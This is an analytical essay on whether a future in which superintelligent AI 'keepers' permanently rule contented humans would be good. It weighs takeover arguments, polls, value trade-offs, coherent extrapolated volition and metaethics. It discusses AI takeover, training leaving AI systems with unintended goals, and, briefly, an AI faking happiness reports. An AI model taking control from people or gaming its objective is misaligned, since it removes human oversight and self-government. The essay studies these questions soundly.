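The biggest factual dispute is whether anything like the reference case could happen. Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certainly couldn't. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review of their book, finds three explicit premises in it: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that every existing plan to prevent this is doomed.

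The second premise matters most here. Engineers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals into it. The goals that made it behave well in training may lead it to behave differently once it has more options. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet things when sweetness meant energy. People now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to please its users might come to want something that merely accompanied pleased users in training, and later find a way to get it without any users.

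*Resources for Chapter 5*, part of the book's online supplement, adds that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even a small amount. The point about efficiency counts against most reasons an AI might have for keeping us as pets. An AI that liked having grateful, talkative creatures around could design some that were more grateful and talkative than we are and easier to feed, much as the AI in AI 2027 does. It would keep humans only if it wanted humans in particular, and it would keep them happy only if it also wanted their lives to go well.

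Some writers reply that humans would be useful to AI. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Gregory Stock points out that people already work day and night to build its power stations and chip factories, and do it cheaply. He also argues that AI would rather be in space than on a wet planet, so it has no reason to compete with us for the Earth. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *living with agi how to avoid extinction*, suggests that an AI might keep a small population as caretakers in case its own systems failed, and keep them happy so that they do the job. One reader doubted that this would last, because simulations of happy agents might be simpler to run than people.

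These arguments have the same weakness as Butler's, which is that the machines might stop needing people. Stock himself explains that an AI could easily get rid of people by spending a century making them depend on it for everything and then switching itself off.

A much better argument is that an AI could spare us using very little of its resources. Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, made it in 2023 in an exchange with Soares on LessWrong. Most people care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. If an AI cared about humans even a tiny amount, that might be enough for it to spare us, because it would have so many resources.

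The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that used the light of 100 billion stars but left the Earth its usual share would give up about one part in 2 × 10²⁰. If it devoted a trillionth of that starlight to humans, they would have a tenth of a star's output, or more than 200 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth today. An AI with the tiny concern for humans that might save them from extinction could therefore also give them a very comfortable life.

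Yudkowsky replied to arguments of this kind in 2024. Bernard Arnault, one of the richest people in the world, then had about 170 billion dollars. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, applied to his wealth, comes to 77 dollars, and he won't send you 77 dollars just because he would hardly miss it. That is right, but Christiano wasn't relying only on how little an AI would give up by leaving humans their sunlight. Very rich people do give money to strangers and pay for nature reserves, because they care a little about them. So the two sides mainly disagree about whether training would leave an AI with any concern for existing humans, and nobody knows how to measure that in a system that doesn't exist yet.

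The AI would also have to care about people in the right way. A commenter on LessWrong worried that an AI might care a great deal about some distorted version of people, and lock them in a pleasure dome or make tiny molecular smiles. Christiano's argument therefore gives more reason to expect that some people will survive than that they will live well.

In April 2023, Christiano estimated a 22 per cent chance that people would build AI systems that take over, and an 11 per cent chance that most people would die because of an AI takeover. He therefore thought a takeover about as likely to leave most people alive as to kill them. These were rough guesses, and they don't cover how the survivors would live.

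The Argument's reviewer says Yudkowsky and Soares assume, without much argument, that any superintelligence built soon must have the power to form and pursue long-term goals. If they are wrong, people might build one that only answers questions honestly and has no wish to destroy humans or keep them as pets. Doubts about extinction are therefore not necessarily reasons to expect a future in which humans are pets.

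### Liking the outcome and refusing the gamble

Someone can think life with kind AI keepers would be wonderful and still campaign against building them. Suppose Maya rates the reference case at 90, a continuation of life today at 60 and extinction at 0. She thinks building superintelligence would lead to the reference case with probability q and otherwise to extinction. The attempt then has an expected value of 90q, which is more than 60 only if q is above two thirds. Maya puts q at 50 per cent, which gives an expected value of 45, so she opposes the attempt.

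Ben rates the reference case at only 65, but he is 95 per cent sure the keepers would be kind, so the attempt is worth 61.75 to him and he narrowly supports it. A journalist who asked Ben and Maya about building superintelligence would probably conclude that Ben liked the human-pet future and Maya didn't, although she likes it much more than he does. Both assume that life would continue much as it is if nobody built superintelligence. If Maya expected a nuclear war instead, she would have to lower her rating of 60 for life without superintelligence, and she might then support the attempt.

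A bleak enough forecast can also make people with opposite values support the same policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say in If Anyone Builds It that there is no fundamental tension between protecting the people alive now and caring about the whole future, including non-human minds. They think backing off from superintelligence for the foreseeable future is best for both. This conclusion depends on their expectation that superintelligence would kill everyone and leave the galaxy lifeless. If they expected AI keepers to treat humans kindly and fill the galaxy with flourishing minds, the two aims could easily conflict.

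### What "if we're lucky" means

Minsky was comparing life as a pet with not surviving. Almost anyone who would rather live than die could agree with him, including Sparrow, without calling that life good. Similarly, when a driver loses a leg in a crash that kills everyone else, people call him lucky because he survived, but nobody concludes that losing a leg is good.

Humans kept by AI are healthier and safer than people today but no longer govern themselves, so whether they are better off depends on how much self-government is worth. Their future will probably look disappointing next to the best one humans could reach, unless that one is not much better. Calling the outcome good without qualification requires a baseline different from either of these.

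Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the Culture a disastrous scenario, although he thought many others were far worse. One of his readers said it was insane to call it catastrophic when failed attempts to make AI safe would probably lead to much worse outcomes. But the two could easily agree on the ranking, with horrors at the bottom, the Culture above them, and a future that humans direct at the top. If so, they disagree only about which of these futures are bad enough to call disastrous.

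Another reader thought that humans would lose power unless they bombed themselves back to the Stone Age, so rule by the kindest possible machines would be a great outcome. Like many critics, this reader uses the best reachable future as the baseline, but disagrees with them about what is reachable. A disagreement about baselines can therefore be another disagreement about facts.

### Two arguments between readers

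A thread on LessWrong began with the practical question of how people could avoid becoming an AI's pets. One commenter thought the AI would have to respect people's property, but that this would be difficult when it was so much cleverer than they were. Similarly, if people tried to respect dogs' property rights, it would be hard to confirm that a dog had agreed to a sale and that nobody had cheated it of everything it owned.

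A second commenter doubted that anything in human values rules out being a pet. People who rebelled against Genghis Khan were less likely to leave descendants, so evolution may have favoured following a powerful leader when one couldn't become the leader. Most people were also raised by powerful beings, their parents. If people's values come from their early experiences, as one theory popular on LessWrong holds, some people will have good associations with dependence and others bad ones. The commenter expected good associations to be more common.

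These arguments might explain why some people wouldn't mind being pets, but they don't show that those who do mind are mistaken, wherever they got the feeling. Someone with happy memories of childhood may still be glad it ended. The commenter's one direct claim about value is that a worthwhile life doesn't require living by one's own strength, since many people today don't live that way. Most critics of the human-pet future would accept this, because they don't claim that the kept humans' lives are worthless.

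The commenter assumed that people might learn to make AIs care enough to keep humans as pets but not enough to do anything better for them, and concluded that it is better to be a happy pet than to be dead. If the alternative is death, there may be no disagreement about values at all.

Other comments showed that people in the thread meant different things by "pet". One used it to mean that humans would no longer influence the course of civilisation, though individuals might have a great deal of freedom in their private lives. Another added that pets don't direct their own lives either. Many people could accept never influencing history and still refuse to let an AI choose their career, so the two futures need to be judged separately.

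Mowshowitz's readers came closer to a real disagreement about values. One was surprised that so many people treated the Culture as a bad outcome. This reader had always thought of freedom as instrumental, extremely useful because it lets people choose what is best for them and protect themselves from harm. But the reader thought people should defer to something else once it knows what they want better than they do.

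A reader who likes Banks's novels objected that the Culture's humans are pets, because they have no way to hold a Mind to account. Pets can live very well, but their owners can abuse them or have them spayed. A defender of the Culture answered that this objection rejects the premise that the Minds are benevolent. The defender compared the humans to plane passengers, who give the pilot complete control and don't want to fly the plane themselves unless they have reason to think they would do it better. The critic replied that a pilot's power ends when the plane lands, and that a pilot who harms the passengers can go to prison.

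After that, they mostly argued about facts, starting with what the Culture is like. The critic cited Banks's *Excession* (1996), in which some Minds plot to start a war and another Mind reads people's thoughts without permission, for which its only punishment is a rude nickname. The defender had concluded from the books that the Minds were truly benevolent, and asked whether the critic's whole objection was that they might not be. The critic answered with a prediction that losing control would be permanent, whereas benevolence might be temporary.

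The critic mentioned in passing a preference for stories in which humans control their own fates, but never said whether a guarantee of permanent kindness would remove the objection. So we know that the defender wouldn't value freedom in itself under such a guarantee, but not whether the critic would. Someone else in the discussion asked the better question of whether people want to be permanent passengers on somebody else's ride. A person who trusts the AI completely and still says no is objecting to the lack of control itself.

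When a dispute about values remains after all the tests, as it seems to between this defender and Amodei, it is usually about whether governing ourselves matters apart from its results. People who agree on that may still disagree about population or the keepers' own lives, but those disputes would arise even if humans were not pets.

### What people say when asked

Polls might show how common each value is, but hardly any describe a future much like the reference case. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, and which of the twelve scenarios in his book they preferred. The first 14,866 respondents, whose answers he published, had chosen to take a survey that accompanied a book about AI, so their views may differ from other people's. Choosing a favourite also doesn't show what someone thinks of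 the other eleven scenarios. A person could prefer a future in which humans share power and still think the benevolent dictator would be excellent.

Other polls mainly measure predictions. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, asked whether AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people, and 17 per cent chose "mostly beneficial". ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, criticised the firm for leading with the 69 per cent who answered "mostly harmful" and called the question a science-fiction hypothetical. A hypothetical doesn't have to be realistic to show what people value. But this one was about what would happen, so a person who would love to have a kind keeper and expects a cruel one will answer "harmful".

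Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52 per cent of 1,004 registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 47 per cent were not very or not at all concerned. The pollsters drew the sample at random from a national voter file, so it is much better than Tegmark's. But a voter might be unconcerned because she thinks AI will never take control, or because she wouldn't mind if it did.

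Larger majorities want people to stay in charge. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of American adults have used a major AI tool, but that people still prefer humans to make decisions with serious consequences. Both findings fit the republican view, but people who simply distrust AI could give the same answers without valuing human control for its own sake.

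The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, surveyed 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This figure doesn't show how many of them would object to being an AI's contented pets. Someone who hoped to become a pet could sensibly want proof of safety first, and someone who would refuse even the kindest keepers could give the same answer, because an AI that humans can control is not a keeper.

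The closest thing to a poll on the human-pet future is a survey Blue Rose Research carried out later in 2026. The firm asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67 per cent had a negative view of an AI-run future, and 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions. The sample was meant to represent American adults, and if it was close to random, the margin of error would be about two points. The first two questions seem nearly the same, but their results differ by eight points, so the gap probably comes more from wording than from chance.

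Teslo concludes that Americans reject AI even when it goes right. She adds that the developers, who admit a real chance of extinction, are asking the public to risk death for a future most people don't want. Luck's comparison with boarding a plane has the same structure.

Teslo's conclusion about values goes further than her evidence. Telling people that a future is hopeful doesn't make them believe it will stay that way. She explains that people sense they would lose control, and with it the leverage they now have through their work and their place in institutions. Leverage is mostly useful for making others treat you well, so people who fear losing it may be predicting that AI, or whoever owns it, would eventually stop being kind.

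Another Blue Rose poll, described in The Bully Pulpit's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work and to say what they would want if that happened. Most did not welcome the chance to spend their time on whatever interested them. Younger people and non-voters liked the idea best, but fewer than 30 per cent of either group called it a good thing. Many respondents said that jobs provide dignity and purpose.

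These answers are better evidence about values, because people were judging a stated future rather than guessing whether it would arrive. But they concern work, not who rules, and people could still govern themselves in a future without jobs. People who have always worked for a living may also prefer the life they are used to, as many of De Brigard's students seem to have done.

### A survey about values

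A survey could isolate the value question by changing only who is in charge. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of two descriptions of a town, with the residents' health, friendships and contentment the same in both. In one, an elected council of residents makes the major decisions. In the other, AI keepers make them, and the residents can never remove the keepers. Both descriptions would include a guarantee that the arrangement will last and that nobody's life will get worse. Respondents would then say how well the residents' lives go and, separately, whether this is a good future. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about four percentage points.

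If people rated the self-governing town higher, self-government would evidently matter to them, but not necessarily very much, because they give up nothing by preferring it. Weijers and Nicholls raised this freebie problem about Boris. Further groups should therefore read about a self-governing town that is worse in some other way, first with slightly more illness, then with much more, then with a war in every generation. Someone who still prefers the council despite the wars cares far more about self-government than someone who switches to the keepers over slightly more illness.

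The researchers should also ask respondents at the end whether they believed that the keepers would stay kind. It would be safer to publish the results both with and without the doubters, because people who find it easy to trust a machine may also care less about being in charge. Leaving out the doubters could therefore make self-government look less popular than it is.

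## What must be specified before the outcome can be judged?

Judging whether the human-pet future is good requires choosing a standard of evaluation, which is a stated set of values together with whose values they are. A survey could measure how much people care about self-government, but not whether this future is good. Writers who rate AI futures often give a verdict without stating their standard.

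Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, mostly asks how a sentient superintelligence might judge humanity. In an appendix, he rates seven futures based on Tegmark's by how they would turn out for humans. He calls rule by a benevolent dictator "good", the protector god "very good" and the zookeeper "very bad". He states no standard for these ratings beyond the column heading, "human perspective".

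Readers can at least tell from the heading that the AI's own interests don't count. Van Belle rates "enslaved god", in which the AI carries out a human elite's wishes, as "good or bad", although elsewhere in the paper he calls enslaving conscious AI systems highly immoral. But "human perspective" could mean what is good for humans or what humans would approve of, and he doesn't say which goods he counted. He remarks that any government limits people's freedom, so perhaps he doesn't think it matters much whether the ruler is an AI.

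The ratings change a good deal if only one good counts.

| Future | Van Belle's rating | If only happiness counts | If only freedom from domination counts | If only knowing who is in charge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protector god | Very good | Very good | Very bad | Very bad |
| Benevolent dictator | Good | Good or very good | Very bad | Very good |
| Enslaved god | Good or bad | Depends on what the AI's owners want | Bad for everyone except the owners | Probably good |
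| Zookeeper | Very bad | Very bad | Very bad | Very good |

Someone who cared only about freedom from domination would condemn both the protector god and the benevolent dictator, since they have equal power over people. That person would also have to prefer extinction to the benevolent dictator, because extinction would leave nobody to dominate. Someone who cared only about knowing the truth would rank the dictator far above the god, who hides, but would also have to praise the zoo. Hardly anyone holds a standard this narrow. Real standards include several goods, and the verdict depends on how they are combined.

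### What a complete standard includes

Anyone who calls the reference case good or bad needs to state six things.

1. Which goods count, and how heavily. Happiness favours the reference case and self-government counts against it, so a standard that merely lists both gives no verdict.
2. Whose values the standard uses. A commenter on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, part of an online reference work on AI safety, lists some candidates. Every living person might get equal weight, or the rich might get more because they have more influence now. If everyone who has ever lived gets a say, the dead will outvote the living by about fourteen to one.
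3. When those people hold the values. People alive today and people born under the keepers may give opposite answers.
4. Whether the values are actual or idealised. Someone who would refuse the keepers now might accept them after a century of careful thought, or the other way round.
5. Which beings count. A person can care how well dogs live without giving dogs a say in choosing the standard, and can care about the keepers' lives in the same way if the keepers are conscious.
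6. Which baseline applies, such as extinction or life today.

A complete verdict might be that the reference case is bad by the actual values of adults alive in 2026, each counted equally. It would also state the assumptions that most of these adults value happiness and self-government about equally, care only about humans, and compare the outcome with life today. This is clumsy, but readers can check it and see which part to change if they want a different verdict.

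### How much is self-government worth?

Invented numbers show how the weights work. Suppose the human-pet future scores 95 out of 100 for happiness and 0 for self-government, while a self-governing future scores 80 and 100. If happiness has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and self-government has the rest, the pets' total is 95w and the free people's is 80w + 100(1 − w). The pets come out ahead only if

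95w > 80w + 100(1 − w),

which simplifies to 115w > 100, so w must be above about 0.87. Someone who thinks happiness matters six times as much as self-government would still choose the free future, while someone who thinks it matters seven times as much would choose the pets.

This doesn't show that self-government nearly always wins, because the example assumes that free people are almost as happy as pets. If wars and disease reduced their happiness to 40, the pets would win whenever w was above about 0.65. The result also depends on where each scale ends. Giving the free future 100 for self-government assumes that nobody could have more. If it deserves only 50, perhaps because one citizen among billions has so little influence, the threshold in the original example falls to about 0.77. A weight therefore means little unless we specify what a point on each scale represents.

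Some critics would protect self-government with an absolute rule instead of weighing it against happiness. Amodei seemed to state such a rule when he wrote that people should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. No value of w can express that rule. If w is above zero, however small, a big enough gain in happiness will justify some small loss of self-government. At w = 0.01, raising happiness from 0 to 100 adds 1 to the total, while losing a point of self-government subtracts only 0.99. If w is zero, no amount of happiness can justify the loss, but happiness then counts for nothing, and the formula gives a miserable free society the same score as an equally free, joyful one.

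People who accept the rule still think misery matters, but they would first exclude every future in which humans lose self-government, and then choose the happiest of those that remain. The rule needs a baseline for measuring that loss, and it gives no guidance if every available future involves some loss.

### What an AI would aim for

If engineers told a system only to maximise reported happiness, it would choose the pets, since 95 is more than 80. Leaving self-government out of the instructions has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, even if nobody decided it was worthless.

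Yudkowsky (2004) makes the same point about longer lists in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and if programmers copied ten of them into an AI, it would disregard the rest. It might then keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty, as the robots do in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947). Yudkowsky thought such a mistake in reality would more likely kill everyone, because people careless enough to choose such a goal would probably botch the engineering too. Even if the engineering worked, an AI that maximised reported happiness might find it easier to produce the reports than to make people happy.

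Telling the AI to follow "human values" doesn't solve the problem either, because people put different weights on the same goods. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Worley's formal definition of alignment, in which an AI is aligned with a person over a set of options if it ranks one option at least as high as another whenever the person does. A person who gives happiness a weight of 0.9 scores the pet future at 85.5 and the free future at 82. A person who gives it 0.5 scores them at 47.5 and 90. Because these two people rank the futures in opposite orders, an AI can be aligned with both only if it is indifferent between the futures, which gives it no basis for choosing one.

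Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of *The New Atlantis*, have objected to the whole project of friendly AI on similar grounds. According to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, they think its criteria work only if people can predict outcomes very well and are certain, and agree, about how to value them.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what people would agree on, so that programmers wouldn't have to write down anyone's list of values. He called the goal coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

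The simplest extrapolation corrects a mistake about facts. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A doesn't help him. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. If his real motive is hatred, which he hopes to outgrow, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing, Yudkowsky would say that Fred's extrapolated volition doesn't include the murder.

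The AI would then look for agreement among everyone's extrapolated wishes. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and it would leave people's options open where it couldn't predict what they would decide.

These rules make the human-pet future hard to approve. If a tenth of humanity would still firmly refuse to be kept after long reflection, their refusal might be enough to block it. But within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules about agreement might belong in a description of a nice place to live rather than in the AI's starting instructions. He worried that they would make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first ideas.

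An AI that carried out this plan would have as much power as the keepers, so Sparrow could object to it too. Yudkowsky imagined it setting a few background rules, which people could learn and use like laws of nature, without managing the details of anyone's life. It would also replace itself or shut down if people would want that on reflection, whereas the keepers in the reference case never relent. Arbital describes the plan as far too difficult a goal for the first advanced AI.

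### Would idealised people agree?

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values won't converge as one of the idea's main problems. Arbital proposes that the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but it should let people choose their own pizza toppings because they will never agree on them.

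Disagreement about the human-pet future is harder to leave unresolved than a difference in taste, because an arrangement that nobody can escape has to be the same for everyone. The closest thing to individual choice would be to let some people live as pets on one continent while others governed themselves on another. That might be a good compromise, but it isn't the reference case, and people would still have to decide what happens to children born on the continent they wouldn't have chosen.

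Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons to expect people to disagree more as they get more of what they want. Hedonists and desire theorists both favour good health, because healthy people enjoy life more and get more of what they want. With advanced enough technology, hedonists might aim for something like undifferentiated bliss. People in that state would have hardly any meaningful desires left to fulfil, so desire theorists would see little value in it.

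Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. In the reference case, the keepers have already provided the health and safety that people of almost every outlook want, which may be why the case divides people so sharply.

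Other philosophers are more hopeful. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines Michael Smith's argument that informed and rational people would converge on moral questions. His evidence is that moral debate has tended to end in agreement. But people can come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with who is right. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, when the American government was pressing the Church hard to give it up.

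Past moral progress has also often depended on wronged groups speaking up for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people could design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and never complain. The same would be true of humans whose keepers had bred them to be docile. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a very good future is more likely to come from bargaining between people who partly disagree than from everyone reaching the same view.

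Agreement wouldn't guarantee a good result. Arbital discusses the possibility that 90 per cent of people, however well informed, would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. The proposed safeguard lets an idealised version of the project's contributors accept or reject the whole result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given the power. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down. Anyone who adds this safeguard must think an outcome can be bad even if idealised humanity wants it.

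In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith raises a problem that arises even when only one person is choosing. We could idealise her by giving her more facts, more time or a calmer temper, and the different versions of her might judge life under the keepers differently. She needs values to decide which version to trust, but her idealised self was supposed to tell her what to value. Carlsmith concludes that idealised values can't provide a privileged standard unless some strong factual assumptions hold. The person can still ask what she would think after a hundred years of reading, but she has to decide for herself how much weight to give the answer.

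### Is one standard correct?

Suppose Anna and Tom share every forecast and use the same baseline, but she still calls the reference case good and he calls it bad. What they should do next depends partly on what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true, which are questions in metaethics.

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, at least one of Anna and Tom is mistaken, and both are if the outcome is neither good nor bad. Anna and Tom can then keep looking for the answer, and a superintelligence might help them find it. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bostrom's suggestion that our most celebrated philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. But Anna and Tom can't work out from realism alone which of them is wrong, and people who learned the answer might not care enough to act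 on it.

Relativists think a moral claim is true or false only relative to some standard. Anna's and Tom's verdicts are each true by their own standards, so no discovery will show that either is mistaken. They can still look for shared values or strike a bargain. Critics object that Anna and Tom seem to contradict each other, whereas on this view each could accept that the other had said something true. Relativists don't have to be tolerant, since Tom's own standard may require him to fight the keepers.

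On one related view, what a person should do depends on what an idealised version of that person would care about. In Arbital's version, the word "right" refers to what the speaker's present values would lead to on reflection, and it keeps that meaning even if someone later changes those values. So if keepers trained everyone to approve of being kept, the training would not make it right in the sense people use the word today.

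In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith asks whether subjectivism can explain the authority morality seems to have. He considers an AI that wants only paperclips. If what the AI should do depends on what it cares about, it isn't making a mistake when it turns people into paperclips, even though people have every reason to stop it.

Expressivists think that people who call something good are mainly expressing approval, not reporting a fact. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson compared moral disputes to a disagreement between two people choosing a restaurant together, when one wants music and the other doesn't. Neither has to be wrong about anything, but they can't both get their way. On this view, Anna and Tom have conflicting attitudes, which new facts, stories or experience could change. If nothing does, they will have to compromise, or one of them will have to win.

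People don't need to settle metaethics to agree on what follows from each standard. A moral realist and a relativist can both work out that the pet future ranks below the alternative when happiness has half the weight. But people may have to decide whether to build AIs that would keep humans as pets long before anyone knows which weight, if any, is correct.

### Betting on several theories

One way to decide under moral uncertainty is to weight each future's score under a moral view by one's confidence in that view, then add the results. Suppose a voter is 60 per cent confident that only happiness matters and 40 per cent confident that only self-government does. Using the earlier scores, the pet future gets 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 0 = 57, and the free future gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 = 88. By this method she should choose the free future even though she thinks the pet future is probably better,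 because she gives up only 15 points if happiness is all that matters and gains 100 if self-government is.

This depends on treating a point of happiness under one theory as equal to a point of self-government under the other. If a point of happiness is worth ten times as much, the pets' future wins by 570 to 520. Philosophers have no agreed way to compare the stakes across theories. A strict rule is even harder to include in the calculation. If breaking it is infinitely bad, someone who thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the rule is correct must always obey it.

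Bostrom's parliamentary model doesn't require measuring different moral theories' values on one scale. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely it is to be right, and the delegates bargain. A small group of delegates can concede most questions to win the one they care about most. Arbital applies the idea to people, and suggests that a minority who cared strongly about animals could protect them, since most other people would gain little from hurting animals.

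The outcome depends heavily on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. In the original version, each of them would then have some chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg showed why this is dangerous with an example in which 1 per cent of the delegates sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99 per cent, failing to agree has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. They would therefore hand the 1 per cent the whole future in exchange for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky accepted that this was more than enough reason to reject that fallback.

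### Avoiding what nearly everyone condemns

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, look for outcomes that almost any moral theory would reject. They define a suffering risk as one that could cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than there has ever been on Earth. Utilitarians, people who believe in rights, and people who give priority to the worst off all want to prevent such suffering. If a measure would reduce the risk of suffering but make extinction more likely, or the reverse, Sotala and Gloor would rather look for an alternative that avoids the trade-off than have people with different values fight over it.

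Their advice is useful to anyone thinking of building keepers, because a failed attempt could leave people much worse off than in Tegmark's zoo. But it doesn't show that the reference case, in which every human is content, would be bad.

Sotala and Gloor also describe a view, found in Buddhist and Epicurean thought, that happiness is the absence of suffering. On this view, a perfectly tranquil person lacks nothing, so more intense pleasures would not improve her life. Anyone who accepts this should think that the kept humans live about as well as anyone could, provided they are completely content.

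People don't fully agree about suffering either. Sotala and Gloor note that classical utilitarians might accept astronomical amounts of it if that were the only way to create even more happiness.

### Keeping the choice open

In the reference case, once humans are kept, they can never choose to be free. Even someone who thinks kept life is probably better therefore has a reason to stay free for now, since people who govern themselves can still choose to be kept later.

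Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that careful thought would show that kept life is better than freedom. If so, kept life is worth 90 and freedom 60. If not, kept life is worth 30 and freedom 80. People can then do one of three things.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Accept the keepers now | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72 |
| Refuse them forever | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66 |
| Wait, find out, then choose | 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 |

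Waiting is worth 15 points more than accepting now, before subtracting any losses from the delay. The whole advantage comes from learning the answer. If further thought would never settle the question, people would make the same choice later with the same information.

Yudkowsky reasoned similarly about the AI itself. He wanted its starting instructions to contain as few extra rules as possible, because adding a rule later is easier than removing one that is already part of the system.

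But freedom doesn't keep every option open. Free people might destroy themselves, or come to depend on AI so gradually that they lose the ability to refuse it. They might turn down kind keepers and later find that only unkind ones are available. And a generation that chose permanent keepers would take the choice away from everyone born afterwards, so the argument for keeping options open would apply again.

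It therefore favours keepers whom people can dismiss over keepers whom they can't, unless the power to dismiss them is itself dangerous. People might, for example, send the keepers away in a moment of anger and then start a war. Van Belle mentions a reversible arrangement, in which an AI would offer people private fantasy worlds that met all their needs and let them leave. Someone who hopes to be kept could try that without committing anyone else.

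### What waiting costs

About 60 million people die each year, and keepers as capable as those in the reference case could presumably save most of them. If humanity deliberated for thirty years, few people now over seventy would live to see the decision.

Delay may also mean that some future people never live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that every year the galaxies remain unsettled wastes energy that could have supported an enormous number of people. Sotala and Gloor think this may persuade classical utilitarians to run serious risks of suffering. But Bostrom himself concluded that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed, because making an existential catastrophe one percentage point less likely would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. People who count only those alive today have a better reason to hurry, since the people they care about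 will die during the wait.

A disaster could also happen during the wait. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year of one that leaves nothing of value. A thirty-year wait would then reduce the 87 points in the example to about 75, which is still better than the 72 from accepting the keepers now. A forty-year wait would reduce them to about 71, so with these numbers it is worth waiting a few decades at most.

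Another problem with waiting is that others may not wait. Van Belle argues that well-funded groups with worse aims are already trying to build human-level AI, so those with better aims shouldn't hold back too much. This is a reason for a developer not to stop alone, but a weaker reason to oppose an agreement that binds all developers. A developer who feels forced to go ahead can also still try to build advisers that people can dismiss, rather than keepers.
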